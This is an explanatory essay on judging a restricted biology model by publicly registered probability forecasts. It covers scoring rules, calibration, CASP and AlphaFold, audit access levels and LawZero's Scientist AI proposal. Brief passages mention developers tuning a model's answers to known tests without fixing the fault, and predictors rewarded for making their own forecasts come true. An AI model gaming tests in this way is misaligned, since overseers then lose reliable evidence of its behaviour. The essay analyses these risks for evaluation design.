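# Testing a restricted AI model's calibration with predictions registered in advance

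## What a gated predictor is and how its forecasts are registered and scored

A gated predictor is an AI model that outputs probabilities about the world and that only users approved by its custodian, the organisation that holds it, may run. Most scientists, regulators and journalists don't have access, so they cannot test the model with their own questions. A registry partly solves this problem by keeping a dated public record of predictions, made before anyone knows the outcomes and left unaltered afterwards. The custodian uses the model to produce a probability that, for example, a drug trial will succeed or a protein will bind its target. The registry stores the number, and anybody can compare it with the result once that is known. After enough results, they can check the model's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated,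 events given an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time.

Weather services have worked this way since the 1960s, issuing probabilities of rain and scoring them against whether it rained. The scores in use today come largely from meteorology. Unlike a weather service, which forecasts for the public and learns the outcomes daily, the custodian of a closed scientific model has reasons to keep some forecasts private and may wait months or years for the outcomes.

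### Why a custodian would close a scientific model

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for biology and drug discovery, is a current example. Much of the knowledge that helps a chemist improve a gene therapy would also help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* linked the limits on access to this problem, citing researchers' warnings that people could use models trained on biological data to design dangerous pathogens.

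General-purpose chatbots deal with the overlap by refusing some questions, which also frustrates legitimate researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published with the June version of the model, describes a different approach. OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies mainly on vetting customers, so opening the model to everyone would remove its primary safeguard. The model still refuses plainly malicious requests, and OpenAI monitors use and can revoke access, but no automated filter blocks risky answers in real time. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, one level below "Critical", under its Preparedness Framework, which tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm.

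Access to GPT‑Rosalind has widened over the year. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the model on 16 April as a research preview for qualified enterprise customers in the United States. In late May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extended access to vetted developers and US government partners working on defence against biological threats. Eligible organisations outside the United States could apply from June, and the model left research preview on 11 September. On 15 October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* added sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories.

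An applicant has to show that it does legitimate research with a clear public benefit. OpenAI's *Request access*, the form used during the preview, also asked for a named person accountable for safety, controls against misuse by insiders, and prompt removal of access from staff who no longer need it. The person submitting the form had to verify their identity with a government document. By late November, access had two tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery covers everyday scientific work, with stricter monitoring. Research covers frontier biology, and a limited set of organisations in that tier can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

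Approval in either tier covers internal work by authorised staff, and customers may not give outsiders access to the model through a product, an agent or a service. A university laboratory with access could therefore run its own tests on the model, but could not set up a public page where sceptics type in their own questions.

GPT-Rosalind is a general reasoning model for biologists that can also make forecasts. It acts as a gated predictor when someone asks it for a probability. Other designs, such as the Scientist AI proposed by the nonprofit LawZero, make estimating probabilities the main task. The registry works the same way for both kinds of model because it requires only a probability and a date.

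### The evidence outsiders have

People without access have had to rely mainly on results that OpenAI chose to publish. At launch, these included results on two public benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind had the best performance among models with published scores on BixBench, a test of data analysis in biology. On LABBench2, which covers research work such as searching the literature and designing protocols, GPT-Rosalind beat the general model GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks.

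A more telling test used unpublished RNA sequences, which the model could not have seen in training. OpenAI ran it with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies with AI and supplied the sequences. The model predicted a sequence's function in one task and generated new sequences in the other. OpenAI compared the results with 57 past scores from human experts. It reported that the best of ten model submissions ranked above the experts' 95th percentile on prediction and at about the 84th on generation.

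Reporting only the best of ten submissions inflates the result. If each submission were no better than a random draw from the human scores, the best of ten would still land above the 95th percentile about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and above the 84th more than 80% of the time. Ten attempts by one model probably resemble each other more than ten random draws would, so the true inflation is likely to be smaller. But the announcement doesn't include a typical submission's score for comparison. The Next Web called the exercise a third-party evaluation, but the model's maker ran it jointly with a partner and reported the results itself.

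OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, the post on the June update, also reported a score of 63.2% for GPT-Rosalind against 55.8% for GPT-5.5 on LabWorkBench. This benchmark uses proprietary data and consists of questions about how a change to a laboratory procedure affects the outcome. The gains were smaller on two other in-house tests, at 27.5% against 25.1% in medicinal chemistry and 21.6% against 20.4% in genomics.

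The system card describes a test that comes closer to forecasting. Each problem gave the model five very similar protein designs aimed at the same spot on a target. The prediction program AlphaFold 2 rated all five as likely to bind, but only one had bound in the laboratory. The model had to find it without knowing that there was just one. The private data covered 43 target proteins. OpenAI set 50% correct as the level at which it would worry about misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) has sections on further prediction tasks, including predicting whether altered shells of AAV, a virus used to deliver gene therapies, package properly.

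These tests measure how often the model is right, or how it ranks. But a scientist deciding whether to spend three months on an experiment needs to know how far to trust the model when it puts the chance of success at 80%. The percentage of correct answers does not show this, because a lucky guess counts the same as a confident, well-founded answer. Outsiders also cannot rerun the private tests, because they have neither the data nor the model.

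### One prediction, from question to score

Suppose a university laboratory has designed a new variant of an industrial enzyme and is about to test how well it withstands heat. A registered prediction about that experiment would go through six steps.

1. **The question.** The question setter, whoever chooses which questions the model must answer, writes down exactly what will count: "Will variant 17 keep at least half its activity after one hour at 60 °C, averaged over three runs, by 1 March 2027?" The wording also has to cover a failed experiment, for instance by declaring the question void if the laboratory completes fewer than three runs. The setter could be the laboratory, a neutral body or the custodian. It matters which, because whoever picks the questions can pick easy ones.

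2. **The probability.** The custodian runs the model, which returns 80%. This step takes place behind the gate. Outsiders do not see which version of the model answered, how many times the custodian asked, or whether a member of staff adjusted the number.

3. **The seal.** The custodian computes a commitment, a coded fingerprint that fixes the prediction without showing it, and sends it to the registry, whose operator dates and publishes it. The custodian controls the content and the operator controls the date. Sealing keeps the laboratory from learning the forecast, which might otherwise colour its reading of a borderline run. It also suits forecasts that would be hazardous to publish. Where neither concern applies, the custodian can simply post the 80% in plain sight.

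4. **The outcome.** The laboratory runs the experiment and records the result. Someone then has to rule whether the result meets the wording of the question, and that ruling is worth most when it comes from a person who has not seen the forecast.

5. **The opening.** The custodian releases the prediction, and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. Only the custodian can do this, so it could decline to open a prediction that turned out badly. The unopened commitment would remain in the registry for all to see.

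6. **The score.** The question is now settled, meaning that its outcome is known and its prediction can be scored. The registry operator adds the score to the running record. No trust is needed at this point, because any reader can redo the arithmetic.

The custodian must carry out the second and fifth steps because it has the model and the key to the seal. Other parties can choose the questions, date the forecasts and rule on the outcomes, and the record's independence depends mostly on whether they do.

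As of December 2026, there is no known case of a custodian running a public registry like this for a restricted scientific model. OpenAI's launch posts, access terms and June system card for GPT-Rosalind do not mention one. The closest equivalent is Bio-Probe, an internal, exploratory evaluation of a different OpenAI model, GPT-6.2. Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of it in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that had not yet been shared publicly from seven academics who ran the experiments in 2025 or 2026. The model receives the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

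In Bio-Probe, the model gives a probability on a real laboratory question whose answer it could not have looked up, which covers most of the first two steps. Bio-Probe lacks the rest of the procedure. The experiments were over before the model answered, OpenAI holds the answers and does the scoring, and no outside body dates the forecasts. With only 21 questions, a few surprising outcomes would change the result substantially.

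A full registry is still a proposal, but most of its parts are already used in other fields. Medical researchers routinely register trials in public databases before they have results. Software engineers use cryptographic commitments every day, and weather services have scored millions of probability forecasts.

### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score carries the name of Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau who proposed it in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. If variant 17 passes the heat test, the 80% forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If the variant fails, the score is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's own version added up the gaps for both possible outcomes, so some publications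 give figures twice as large.)

The squaring may look arbitrary, but it is what makes honesty pay. Let p be the probability that the forecaster really believes and q the one it states. The score it should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q. The forecaster can affect only (q − p)², which reaches its minimum of zero when the forecaster states what it believes. A forecaster that believes 70% but states 90% has an expected score of 0.25 instead of 0.21, and the difference of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 exaggeration.

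Other natural-looking scores lack this property, including the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome. Under that score, a forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.42 for saying so, but a better score of 0.30 for claiming to be certain. Forecasters scored this way would learn to overclaim. Statisticians call a score *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes, as it does with the Brier score.

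The log score is also proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. With natural logarithms, the 80% forecast scores 0.22 if the enzyme passes and 1.61 if it fails.

The Brier score and the log score treat confident mistakes differently. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.998, which are nearly the same because the Brier score can't exceed 1. Their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of 0% would score infinity. For rare and dangerous events, the difference between 1% and 0.1% may be exactly what users care about, which is a reason to use the log score. But one careless forecast of 0% can make the score for an entire record infinite, so a registry that uses the log score needs a rule for extreme answers, such as a floor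 of 0.1%. A registry can also publish both scores, as long as it specifies beforehand which one will decide the verdict.

### Calibration against discrimination

A single average hides the difference between two virtues. Calibration is one. The other is discrimination, how far the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Allan Murphy, an American meteorologist, showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score so that both appear. (Murphy's word for discrimination was "resolution", which forecasters now also use for the settling of a question.)

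The split starts by sorting the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. In a group where the forecaster said f and the event happened with frequency h, the average Brier score is (f − h)² + h(1 − h). This is the same algebra as before, with the observed frequency h in the place of the belief p. The first part is the group's calibration error. The second part measures how mixed the outcomes within the group were. Averaged over all the groups, that mixture equals the mixture in the whole set of questions minus the spread between the groups. Hence Murphy's formula:

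Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination.

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, the share of all questions on which the event happened. It depends only on the questions, so the forecaster cannot change it. Calibration error is the average of (f − h)² over all forecasts, and discrimination is the average of (h − b)². The formula is exact when all forecasts in a group are identical. If a registry groups 78% and 83% together as "about 80%", the formula needs small extra terms.

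Take twenty forecasts. The model says 80% ten times, and six of those events happen. It says 20% ten times, and two happen.

- The base rate is 8 out of 20, or 0.4, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.
- In the 80% group the gap between forecast and frequency is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which squares to 0.04. The 20% group is exactly right. Calibration error is the average of 0.04 and 0, or 0.02.
- The observed frequencies, 0.6 and 0.2, each lie 0.2 from the base rate. Discrimination is 0.04.

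The Brier score is 0.24 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.22. Averaging the twenty squared gaps gives the same figure.

It helps to put other forecasters through the same twenty questions.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model (80% and 20%) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| The model, corrected to 60% and 20% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Always the base rate, 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
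| Always 50% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| The model with its labels swapped | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 1.19 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, a user has noticed that events the model rates at 80% happen about 60% of the time, and reads its forecasts accordingly. Calibration error is the easier fault to correct, because anyone with a long enough record can adjust for it without access to the model, whereas nobody can add discrimination from outside. The swapped forecaster gives 20% where the model gave 80%, and 80% where it gave 20%. It keeps the full 0.04 for discrimination, because that term measures only how far apart the groups' outcome rates are, not which group received the higher forecast. The error appears in the calibration term instead, so a registry that published only one of the two terms could mislead its readers badly.

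The third row shows a problem with certifying a model on calibration alone. A forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated on these questions, because 40% of the events happened, and is therefore better calibrated than the model. This forecaster needs to know only how often experiments of this kind succeed, and nothing about enzymes or any individual experiment.

A low Brier score also doesn't prove much by itself. If only one candidate in ten succeeds, a forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.09, far better than the model's 0.22, because those questions are less uncertain. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable. A fair comparison needs a benchmark forecaster, which is a simple or public source of probabilities for the same questions. In the example, always forecasting the base rate scores 0.24, so the model's 0.22 is an improvement of about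 8%.

That 8% matters more than its size suggests because it comes from the part of the score that a user can act on. Suppose the twenty questions are about twenty enzyme variants and the laboratory can make only ten. The base-rate forecaster gives every variant the same probability, so the laboratory has to choose at random and will get four working enzymes on average. If it makes the ten that the overconfident model rated at 80%, it gets six.

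## The case for judging a closed model by its record

The laboratory with the twenty enzyme variants could use the model's forecasts without knowing how the model had arrived at them. Defenders of a public registry generalise from cases like this, arguing that a long record of well-calibrated probabilities gives users enough reason to rely on a model's forecasts, even if no one outside its developer has seen the model.

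### The prequential principle

The statistician Philip Dawid developed this idea into a theory in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). He called the approach "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". Its central rule is to judge a forecaster only by the forecasts it issued and what then happened.

Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, state the rule more exactly. If a forecaster issues forecasts f₁, f₂, … and the outcomes are x₁, x₂, …, any measure of how well the forecasts match the outcomes should depend only on those two lists, not on the strategy, if any, behind the forecasts.

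The rule excludes some questions that sound reasonable, such as what chance of rain on Friday a forecaster would have given on Monday, before seeing the midweek weather. Two forecasters could issue identical forecasts every day of the week and still differ on that point. A judge who insists on the Monday figure is grading a forecast that nobody issued. In the slides for a lecture, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid calls the rule's approach "black-box" because it considers performance, not the truth or beauty of the underlying theory.

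This would be an empty rule if judges needed the hidden strategy to do their statistics. Dawid and Vovk show that for many useful tests they do not. One test of calibration takes the number of events that happened, subtracts the number the forecasts implied, and divides by the typical size of that gap when the forecasts are right:

z = Σ(x − p) / √Σp(1 − p).

Over a long record of sound forecasts, z approximately follows the standard bell curve, so a value beyond about 2 in either direction counts against the forecaster. This holds whatever method produced the probabilities, and anyone with the record can calculate z. In the earlier example of twenty forecasts, the probabilities add up to 10 and 8 events happened. The denominator is √(20 × 0.16), or 1.8, so z is −1.1, which could easily be due to chance.

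The guarantee holds only if the forecaster makes each forecast knowing how the earlier ones turned out, as a weather forecaster does each morning. It does not cover a custodian that registers two hundred forecasts on one day, because the outcomes may be correlated.

A forecaster could also pass by luck if forecasts that were too high in one area cancelled forecasts that were too low in another. Outsiders can guard against this by repeating the test on subsets, such as membrane proteins only, or only the forecasts that follow a failure. They may choose any subset, as long as the rule for choosing it uses nothing learned from the outcomes being tested. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability must expect to be calibrated on every such subset in the long run, so a clear failure on one is a failure by the forecaster's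 own standard. Dawid later showed that if two forecasters both pass on enough subsets, their forecasts must eventually agree. This is probably the best theoretical argument for trusting a record, since it means that passing many varied tests leaves little room for error. But the result applies to the long run, and a real registry may have only a few hundred settled questions.

The principle limits the evidence a judge may use but doesn't specify a test, and a poorly chosen test can mislead. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 forecasts from each of four forecasters, only one of whom made ideal use of the available information. On a common calibration check, all four looked essentially the same. They recommend preferring, among calibrated forecasters, the one whose forecasts are most concentrated, and using proper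 scores to rank them. This still requires only the record.

### How people came to trust weather forecasts

Meteorologists were already working much as Dawid recommended. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, and by the time of *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), meteorology was the only field with very large sets of probability forecasts that had been evaluated in detail.

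Nobody could have inspected the mechanism behind those forecasts, because much of it was in the forecasters' heads. They looked at computer output and past climate and then chose a number, and Dawid noted that they didn't need an explicit model to do this. Experienced forecasters were still well calibrated on the whole, and the public learned to plan around a 30% chance of rain without knowing how forecasters arrived at it.

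Weather centres still compare their computer models by results. According to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification (WMO-LCDNV)*, the centres exchange a standard set of scores, produced under detailed procedures from the World Meteorological Organization. Agreement on a standard took a long time. When Brier (1950) proposed his score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, meteorologists had been arguing about verification for more than half a century, largely because they could not agree on what made a forecast good.

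Weather also suits this approach because the answers come quickly and the forecaster cannot skip the difficult days.

### Why past data make a weaker test

Language models learn from a vast amount of published text, including the results of past experiments. Testing a restricted model on finished experiments would be quicker than waiting for new ones, but its training data may have included the answers.

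Suppose a model is tested on 100 published experiments, half of which succeeded. Its training data included the results of 40 of them, and it gives 99% to the 20 successes and 1% to the 20 failures. It has no information about the other 60, half of which also succeeded, so it gives each of them 50%. Its Brier score is 0.15, far better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%, and its calibration is almost perfect. On new experiments of the same kind, it would score 0.25. Neither its score nor its calibration on the old experiments would show this, because neither measure distinguishes remembered results from predictions.

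Testers can use only results from after the model's training ended. Outsiders then have to take the custodian's word for that date, and a result may have circulated in a preprint or conference talk long before publication. Testers can also use private results, as OpenAI did in Bio-Probe, but then everyone else has to trust whoever holds the answers. If the custodian registers the forecast before the experiment takes place, there is no answer to leak. Dawid calls this condition "no peeping" in his slides.

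Answers can also leak in less obvious ways. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) lists several: researchers may process the training and test data together, include a variable that gives away the outcome, or fail to keep the two sets independent. Even careful cross-validation, which repeatedly hides part of the data and predicts it from the rest, lets result A help predict result B and B help predict A. *Prequential Analysis*, the abstract of a tutorial by Dawid, points out that this cannot happen when forecasts follow the order of events.

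The analyst is a separate source of error, even if the model had no prior exposure to the outcomes. Hofman and colleagues illustrate this with earlier work on how far social media posts spread. With the same data and model specification, accuracy is close to 100% when the task is to say whether a post will get at least ten reposts, but R², the share of the variation in repost counts that the model accounts for, is only about 35% when the task is to predict the number of reposts. Accuracy on the first task is so high because few posts reach ten reposts, so a program that always answered "no" would also be right almost every time. A researcher who tried both tasks could publish only the first result without stating anything false.

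Enzyme forecasts allow the same freedom. It may be hard to predict whether variant 17 will keep half its activity, but every chemist in the lab may be able to predict whether it will keep any at all.

Hofman and colleagues propose that researchers register their plans in two stages. Before training a model, researchers write down the research question, the outcome to predict, the inputs, how they will build the test set, the metrics they will report and the simple methods they will compare the model with. After training, but before opening the test data, they add the prediction method and the training details.

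In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman and her colleagues describe watching six doctoral students in machine learning use the scheme to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. When the researchers asked what else the students would have tried after a disappointing test result, three described steps that would probably have spoiled the test, such as retuning the model and running it on the test data again, even though the researchers had already explained the point of registering. Six students are too few to estimate how common such steps are, but these students were trained, were following instructions and had nothing to gain from a good result.

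Hullman concedes that the scheme remains an honour system, because the researchers already have the test data and could lie about when they looked. A registry of forecasts about future experiments is stronger on this point, since the test data do not exist yet. But the operator still has to fix the wording of the questions, the scoring method and the benchmark forecaster in advance, or the repost problem comes back.

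### CASP and the acceptance of AlphaFold

The best precedent in science is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which John Moult and colleagues started in 1994 and which is held every two years. Entrants are given the sequence of amino acids in a protein chain and have to predict the three-dimensional shape the chain folds into. A related project, CAMEO, runs weekly tests.

*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) describes the procedure. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have recently solved but not released, or are still solving. They send the sequences to entrants, who typically have three weeks to submit predictions. Entrants cannot pick easy targets because the organisers choose the proteins, which are harder on average than a random new structure. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* adds that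 independent groups then measure the predictions against the experimental results.

The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the protein that the prediction puts in the right place. A score of about 70 means the overall shape is right, and a score of about 90 means the atomic details are right too. The hardest targets are proteins with no detectable relative among the known structures.

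| CASP round | System | Median GDT, all targets | Median GDT, hardest targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best entrant | – | about 40 |
| 2018 | AlphaFold | 68.5 | 58.9 |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | 92.4 | 87 |

DeepMind (2020), the Google-owned company that built AlphaFold, announced the last of these results on 30 November 2020. The organisers declared that it had essentially solved the prediction problem, and Andrei Lupas, a biologist who assessed the entries, called it a game changer in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. Outsiders could not yet run the program. According to Portside's *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*, DeepMind had said little about the method beyond a brief talk at CASP on 1 December.

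The organisers worried that DeepMind might have cheated, so Lupas set another blind test. The target was a membrane protein from a single-celled microbe, whose structure Lupas's own team had failed to work out in ten years. The team had X-ray data but could not interpret them, so there was no solved structure for anyone to copy. AlphaFold returned a detailed structure, and the team fitted the X-ray data to it within half an hour.

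DeepMind released the code on 15 July 2021, seven and a half months after the announcement. *DeepMind unveils how it solved a 50-year-old scientific challenge* (Kahn, 2021) reported that outside scientists would still have to train the network themselves, but a protein researcher had already checked that the release would run on any protein (*AlphaFold 2 is here*). The field had judged AlphaFold by its record, and that judgment held up under this wider testing. DeepMind did not enter the next CASP, in 2022, but nearly all the high-ranking teams used AlphaFold or a modified version of it.

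Expert judges accepted a closed model on its blind predictions, and they were right. Their job was easier than a registry's would be, for three reasons. The model beat the next best predictions by about 25 points on the hardest targets, so nobody needed delicate statistics. The main score measured the accuracy of predicted shapes, so the result is no evidence about calibration. CASP's entrants also agree to reveal enough about their methods for others to recreate them, which a custodian worried about misuse may be unable to do.

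### What a good record entitles a user to believe

Defenders can support only the narrow claim that the probabilities from this version of the model deserve trust on questions of the same class as those tested, chosen in the same way. The class could be heat tests on variants of industrial enzymes, for instance. Calibration alone is not enough, so the model must also have beaten a benchmark forecaster on the tested questions.

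This claim does not explain why the model succeeds. David Baker, who led a rival team, recalled "doom and gloom" among academics in the months when they knew that AlphaFold worked but not how. Bouatta and colleagues similarly note that predicting a protein's final shape does not explain how it folds, and they compare AlphaFold 2 to a powerful new experimental technique. The comparison helps the case for judging a model by its record, because a laboratory can rely on an instrument that has given the right reading many times before anyone fully understands it.

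A record can also show where a model is weak without showing why. AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five of about 100 targets in 2020. Three were parts of larger complexes, and laboratories had determined the structures of the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) instead of X-ray crystallography. Bouatta and colleagues suggest that NMR structures may be less accurate, in which case the low scores are partly due to errors in the structures used for scoring, or that AlphaFold 2 may have learned to predict the shapes proteins take in crystals, which dominated its training data. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but they give users reason to be cautious about predictions for NMR targets.

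The claim also does not extend to safety. A model can be perfectly calibrated about enzymes and still give dangerous help to the wrong customer. Testing for that requires predictions about the model's own behaviour, like those Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* suggests, in which a developer predicts how its model will do on a new set of tests and a judge scores the predictions.

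## The case that a record is not enough without access to the model

Structural biologists accepted AlphaFold 2 before they could run it, but many protested when DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without the code. They wanted to run the program themselves before trusting its results, and specialists in AI auditing make a similar demand of AI companies. Researchers at LawZero instead base trust on how developers train a model, which a list of past forecasts does not reveal.

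### The dispute over AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and the small molecules used as drugs. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code, and outsiders could use the program only through a website, for non-commercial work. In GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, recalled that within an hour her colleagues were emailing to ask how DeepMind could make claims that they could not test or reproduce.

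Wankowicz and others sent *Nature* a letter of protest on 14 May, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). They complained that readers had received neither the code nor even an executable, a program that people can run without seeing its source code. The website was no substitute because it did not let them test the program on large numbers of molecules. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter. Part of their complaint was about reuse rather than trust. Other groups had built new protein-design tools on AlphaFold 2's open code, which nobody can do with a website or a registry.

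DeepMind first said that the AlphaFold3 website balanced access for research with the company's commercial interests. Its spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using the program to discover drugs, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reprints part of a *Nature* news report. ASBMB's opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* says that *Nature*'s editor-in-chief appeared to cite biosecurity as the reason for restricting access, though DeepMind never explicitly did. The difference matters for gated predictors because a licence that bans commercial use can protect a business but cannot stop someone who has the model from using it to cause harm.

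DeepMind soon promised to release AlphaFold 3 within six months, and did so in November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, and academics could request the weights, the numbers set during training. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reported that the licence barred companies even from using the program's output.

The protesters could already submit proteins of their own choosing to the website, which is more access than a registry would give them. But AlphaFold 3, unlike AlphaFold 2, had no blind record from CASP. The dispute shows that many scientists will not take a developer's word for its own results, though it leaves open whether a good blind record would have satisfied them.

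### Why auditors want more than answers

Casper, Kolt and colleagues make a more general argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They sort audits by what the auditor can see, and every level they describe gives the auditor more access than a registry does, as the table shows.

| Access | What outsiders can do | What this adds to a registry |
|---|---|---|
| Registry only | Score the forecasts that the custodian registers | – |
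| Black-box | Ask the model their own questions | They can reword a question and see whether the answer changes |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | They can compare a stated 80% with the model's internal probabilities |
| White-box | Examine and retrain the whole model | They can search systematically for questions on which it fails |
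| Outside-the-box | Study the training data, methods and internal tests | They can check whether the model had already seen the answers |

Even black-box access would allow a useful check that needs no experiments. If a model gives variant 17 an 80% chance of keeping at least half its activity and an 85% chance of keeping at least three quarters, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because a variant that keeps three quarters also keeps half.

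But Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient. A model can receive so many different inputs that no finite number of queries can guarantee its behaviour without further assumptions. The same problem affects a registry. If a model fails badly on one question in a thousand, a record of 200 randomly chosen questions has an 82% chance of containing no such failure (0.999²⁰⁰). White-box methods can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that would cause failures. They can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For instance, if an auditor suspects that a chatbot adapts its answers to a user's politics, failing to detect those politics anywhere in the model's internal workings is better evidence against the suspicion than any number of even-handed replies.

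Casper and colleagues' argument has less force against the narrow claim that a record can test calibration. They are mainly concerned with audits for harm, where a single failure can matter a great deal, whereas calibration is about averages. They also warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault, but a custodian cannot adjust its forecasts to fit outcomes that do not exist yet. Their concern about rare failures still matters for a user who plans to rely on one high-stakes forecast.

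*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Code and documents show how developers intended a system to work, but querying it gives concrete evidence of what it does. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than deeper access. This argument supports judging a model by its behaviour, but a registry does not provide even the minimum access unless outsiders choose the questions.

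Auditors could get deeper access to a model without the developer publishing it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors develop tests on a mock version, then having the developer run those tests on the real model. Auditors could also work inside the developer's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites, with legal duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors. These arrangements would suit a model that is dangerous to release. But the public would have to trust the auditors, whereas anyone can recalculate a registry's scores. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a weak audit may do harm by giving people false confidence.

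### LawZero's argument from training

LawZero wants to build a system, Scientist AI, around a component called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the Predictor might assign a probability of 0.05.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model toward the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from weighing every candidate explanation of the world by how well it accounts for the data. Suppose two theories of enzyme stability start out equally plausible, and the data are four times as probable under the first as under the second. The first theory then has a weight of 80% and the second 20%. If the first gives variant 17 a 90% chance of passing its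 heat test and the second gives it 40%, the posterior probability that it passes is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

The training objective measures how far the Predictor's answers are from the posterior. It equals zero if they match on every question and is positive otherwise. No computer could weigh every possible explanation, so a real Predictor would only approximate the posterior.

Two rules are meant to keep other aims out of training. Under the first, developers label measurements, computed results and proofs as facts, and record almost everything else as a claim by a particular source. If a company's brochure says that an enzyme survives at 60 °C, the dataset records only that the company said so. The Predictor has to treat the enzyme's stability as an unknown that may help explain the company's claim. Bengio and colleagues expect this to teach the model to explain what people write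 instead of imitating it.

The second rule, consequence-invariance, forbids rewarding a Predictor for what happens after people receive its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose and then makes the forecast come true by throwing the game.

A Predictor that matched the posterior would be cautious wherever the data left several explanations open, because it would average over them. Bengio and colleagues define failures of this caution using a margin ρ, say 0.1. The Predictor fails on a question if it gives more than 1 − ρ/2, or 95%, when the posterior is below 1 − ρ, or 90%. It also fails if it gives less than 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They prove that as training continues, such failures become vanishingly rare among the questions users ask. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio describes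 the hoped-for result as a system that may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

The proof is only a few lines long. Every failure requires a gap of more than 0.05 between the Predictor and the posterior, and the authors have already assumed that large gaps become vanishingly rare with enough training. That assumption therefore does nearly all the work. The accuracy argument has other premises too:

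- The Predictor understands factual statements as people do, even in fields where its training data consist almost entirely of claims.
- Explanations in terms of facts about the world, and not just of who said what, come to dominate the posterior.
- A correct explanation is among the candidates, and the data are informative enough to favour it.
- The causes that operated in the past also govern the events to be forecast.

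If the last two fail, a Predictor could match the posterior perfectly and still be badly calibrated, because the posterior itself would be wrong.

The safety argument needs more. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if it would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit, even behind a guardrail that withholds risky answers. They assume that a Predictor matching the posterior would not be dangerous in this sense, and then ask whether training could produce a dangerous one along the way. Their main theorem is

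probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Before training starts, R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any one level of training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The authors acknowledge that neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

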